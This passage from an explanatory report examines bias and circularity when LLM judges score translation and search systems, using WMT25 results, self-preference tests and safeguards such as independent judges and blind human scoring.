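The scores were also far too high. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ordering of the results, twelve re-ranked systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's grades but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human grades. A reader who saw only the scores from Umbrela's grades would think the task was nearly solved.

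Re-ranking also improved the search results by human standards, so Dietz and colleagues encourage developers to use LLM evaluators in this way. They object only to scoring the resulting system with the same evaluator. They compare this to treating a search program's own top ten results as the correct answers, which would guarantee it a perfect score.

Some of the extra disagreement may come from similarity between the systems. Re-ordering every system's results by the same grades makes the systems more alike, and similar systems are harder to rank even for an independent evaluator. Scoring the re-ranked systems with a second, unrelated LLM would show how much of the extra disagreement is due to circularity. The inflated scores are stronger evidence of circularity, because similarity between systems doesn't explain why Umbrela's scores were so much higher than people's.

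### Do LLM judges favour their own kind of text?

An evaluator can be biased towards a system even if the system's developers never used that evaluator. Dietz and colleagues argue that LLM judges tend to prefer text from their own model family, because they rate text higher when they would be likely to write it themselves. They cite earlier studies and the experience of Valence, which sells AI coaching for employees. Valence found that its LLM evaluator rated coaching sessions as more effective than people did. It now uses separate models to write and to score, and calibrates the scores against human ratings. The account gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the bias was.

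High scores for a judge's own model don't prove bias, because the model may really be better. A fair test compares the judge's preference with that of blind human raters:

bias = (judge's score for own text − judge's score for other text) − (people's score for own text − people's score for other text)

Both sets of scores must be on comparable scales, and the raters must have judged text from both models. The test of GPT-5.5 as a judge of Japanese definitions can't reveal such a preference, because the human annotators scored only GPT-4o's definitions.

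The WMT25 scores allow a rough check for self-preference, because GPT-4.1 was both a judge and a competitor. It scored Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations above its own in 12 of 13 language pairs from English or Czech, by an average of 1.8 points over all 13. Command A, which is unrelated to either model, put Gemini ahead by only 0.5 points on average. People also preferred Gemini in 11 of the 13 pairs. There is no sign here that GPT-4.1 favoured its own translations over Gemini's. However, the scores cover only one pair of models, both now old, and the two judges may use the scale differently.

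The same data do suggest that the LLM judges have a preference for machine text over human text. In four language pairs with human scores from 0 to 100, annotators put the human translation alone in first place. The table shows its lead over Gemini's translation in the human scores and in the average of the two LLM judges' scores. A negative number means Gemini scored higher.

| Language pair | Human translation's lead, by people | Human translation's lead, by LLM judges |
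|---|---|---|
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 17.9 | −9.0 |
| English–Estonian | 4.3 | −5.7 |
| English–Icelandic | 9.9 | −5.5 |
| English–Japanese | 3.4 | −6.2 |

The judges scored Gemini higher than the human translations in all four pairs. Neither judge belongs to Gemini's family, so this isn't self-preference in the narrow sense. The judges may favour predictable wording, which would fit Dietz and colleagues' explanation. The source texts could also explain the result. The human translators worked from the original videos, while the judges had automatic transcripts with errors, so they could mark a correct translation as wrong. But Gemini still scores higher in all four pairs when speech is left out of the human translations' averages. People also scored only about half of the test passages, which makes the comparison less exact.

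*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports a similar puzzle about style in FACET, an LLM judge that works without reference translations. FACET appears to have rated machine translations edited by people above translations that people wrote from scratch. The paper suggests that the edited translations may be more polished, or that the judge may be too lenient towards text that follows the structure of the source and too harsh on freer translations. FACET's developers had no human scores to compare with its own, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right. An extra checking step changed about 10 per cent of the scores but left the order of the systems the same, which shows that the ranking is stable but not that it is unbiased.

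Human scores can have a style bias too. GemTrans's developers found that different reward metrics made its translations more literal or more creative, and they submitted the creative version because they expected people to prefer it. It ranked seventh among the machine systems in the official English–Serbian evaluation. An MT researcher then re-examined nine translations of 40 documents, eight by competing systems and one by the human translator, and marked especially idiomatic passages as well as errors. GemTrans had the largest share of words in idiomatic passages, 5.7 per cent, compared with 4.2 for the human translator and 1.0 for GPT-4.1. It also had more errors than either. An evaluation based only on errors gives no credit for idiomatic writing, so a judge that rewards such writing could seem biased when compared with the official scores.

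It is also unclear whether longer answers on the German law exams scored well because the LLM judge rewards length or because they covered more of the legal problems. One test is to add sentences that repeat what an answer already says. If this raises the judge's score but not blind human scores, the judge is rewarding length. Translation leaves less room for this bias than exam answers or definitions do, because the source largely determines how long the translation should be.

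### How well the safeguards work

The simplest safeguard is to score a system with an evaluator that its developers didn't use. This would have helped at WMT25, where XCOMET scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini in all of the same 13 language pairs from English or Czech, while GPT-4.1 scored Gemini higher in all 13. People also rated Gemini higher in 11 of them.

An evaluator with a different name isn't necessarily independent of the one used in training, though. Trained metrics often learn from the same human ratings, and language models learn from overlapping text. GPT-4.1 was also given the same prompt as one of the evaluators that rewarded Shy-hunyuan-MT during training. *North Small Translate* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to score Cohere's translation model for accuracy and fluency without reference translations. Using another company's model is a sensible precaution if that model didn't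 also help select the training data.

Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family of models for evaluation, or using several judges and excluding the votes of any related to the system being scored. They also advise organisers to keep the judge's identity and prompt secret so that developers can't tune their systems to it. As more systems use LLM judges to choose their outputs, as Wu and colleagues' did in 2026, it will become harder to find a judge that played no part in producing the text it scores.

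Averaging several metrics does not remove an error they share. AutoRank averaged as many as five evaluators and still put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all 14 language pairs where it used them. The organisers had included LLM judges partly to counter systems tuned to trained metrics, but some teams had used the same judging prompt as a reward.

Separate scores are more useful than their average, because a large disagreement between them can be a warning. Laniqo ranked first with XCOMET but 15th with both LLM judges, which would have given researchers a reason to look at its Italian translations. Disagreement is a more useful warning for whole systems than for single passages, where it is normal. Kocmi and colleagues divided the systems' scores for each paragraph into ten equal groups, from worst to best. For 56 per cent of the translated paragraphs, at least two metrics placed the same translation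 four or more groups apart.

Agreement between evaluators is also weak evidence of quality if they all miss the same problem. The prompt for AutoRank's LLM judges named the target language, yet GPT-4.1 scored Shy-hunyuan-MT's Egyptian Arabic translations only 9 points below its own, while human evaluators put the gap at 74 points.

Blind human scoring is the strongest safeguard, because developers can't have the same annotators score thousands of candidates before submitting. The annotators mustn't see the automatic scores. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a language model's answer first tended to agree with it, even when it was clearly wrong. They recommend planting false answers to check that annotators are still paying attention.

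The human sample must also include systems that scored badly on the metrics. The WMT25 organisers used AutoRank to help choose which systems people would score, and 25 English–Japanese systems never got a human score as a result. If the metrics underrated any of them, there were no human scores to correct the error. For 2026, WMT planned to have people score every team's main entry, apart from obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking.

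A useful check can be fairly small. Suppose the difference between two systems' human scores for the same passage has a standard deviation of 25 points. Over 100 passages, the average difference then has a standard error of 2.5 points, which is probably small enough to detect a gap like the 5.9 points between Gemini and Shy-hunyuan-MT in English–Japanese. Detecting a gap half that size equally reliably would take about 400 passages, roughly the number of annotations each system received at WMT25.
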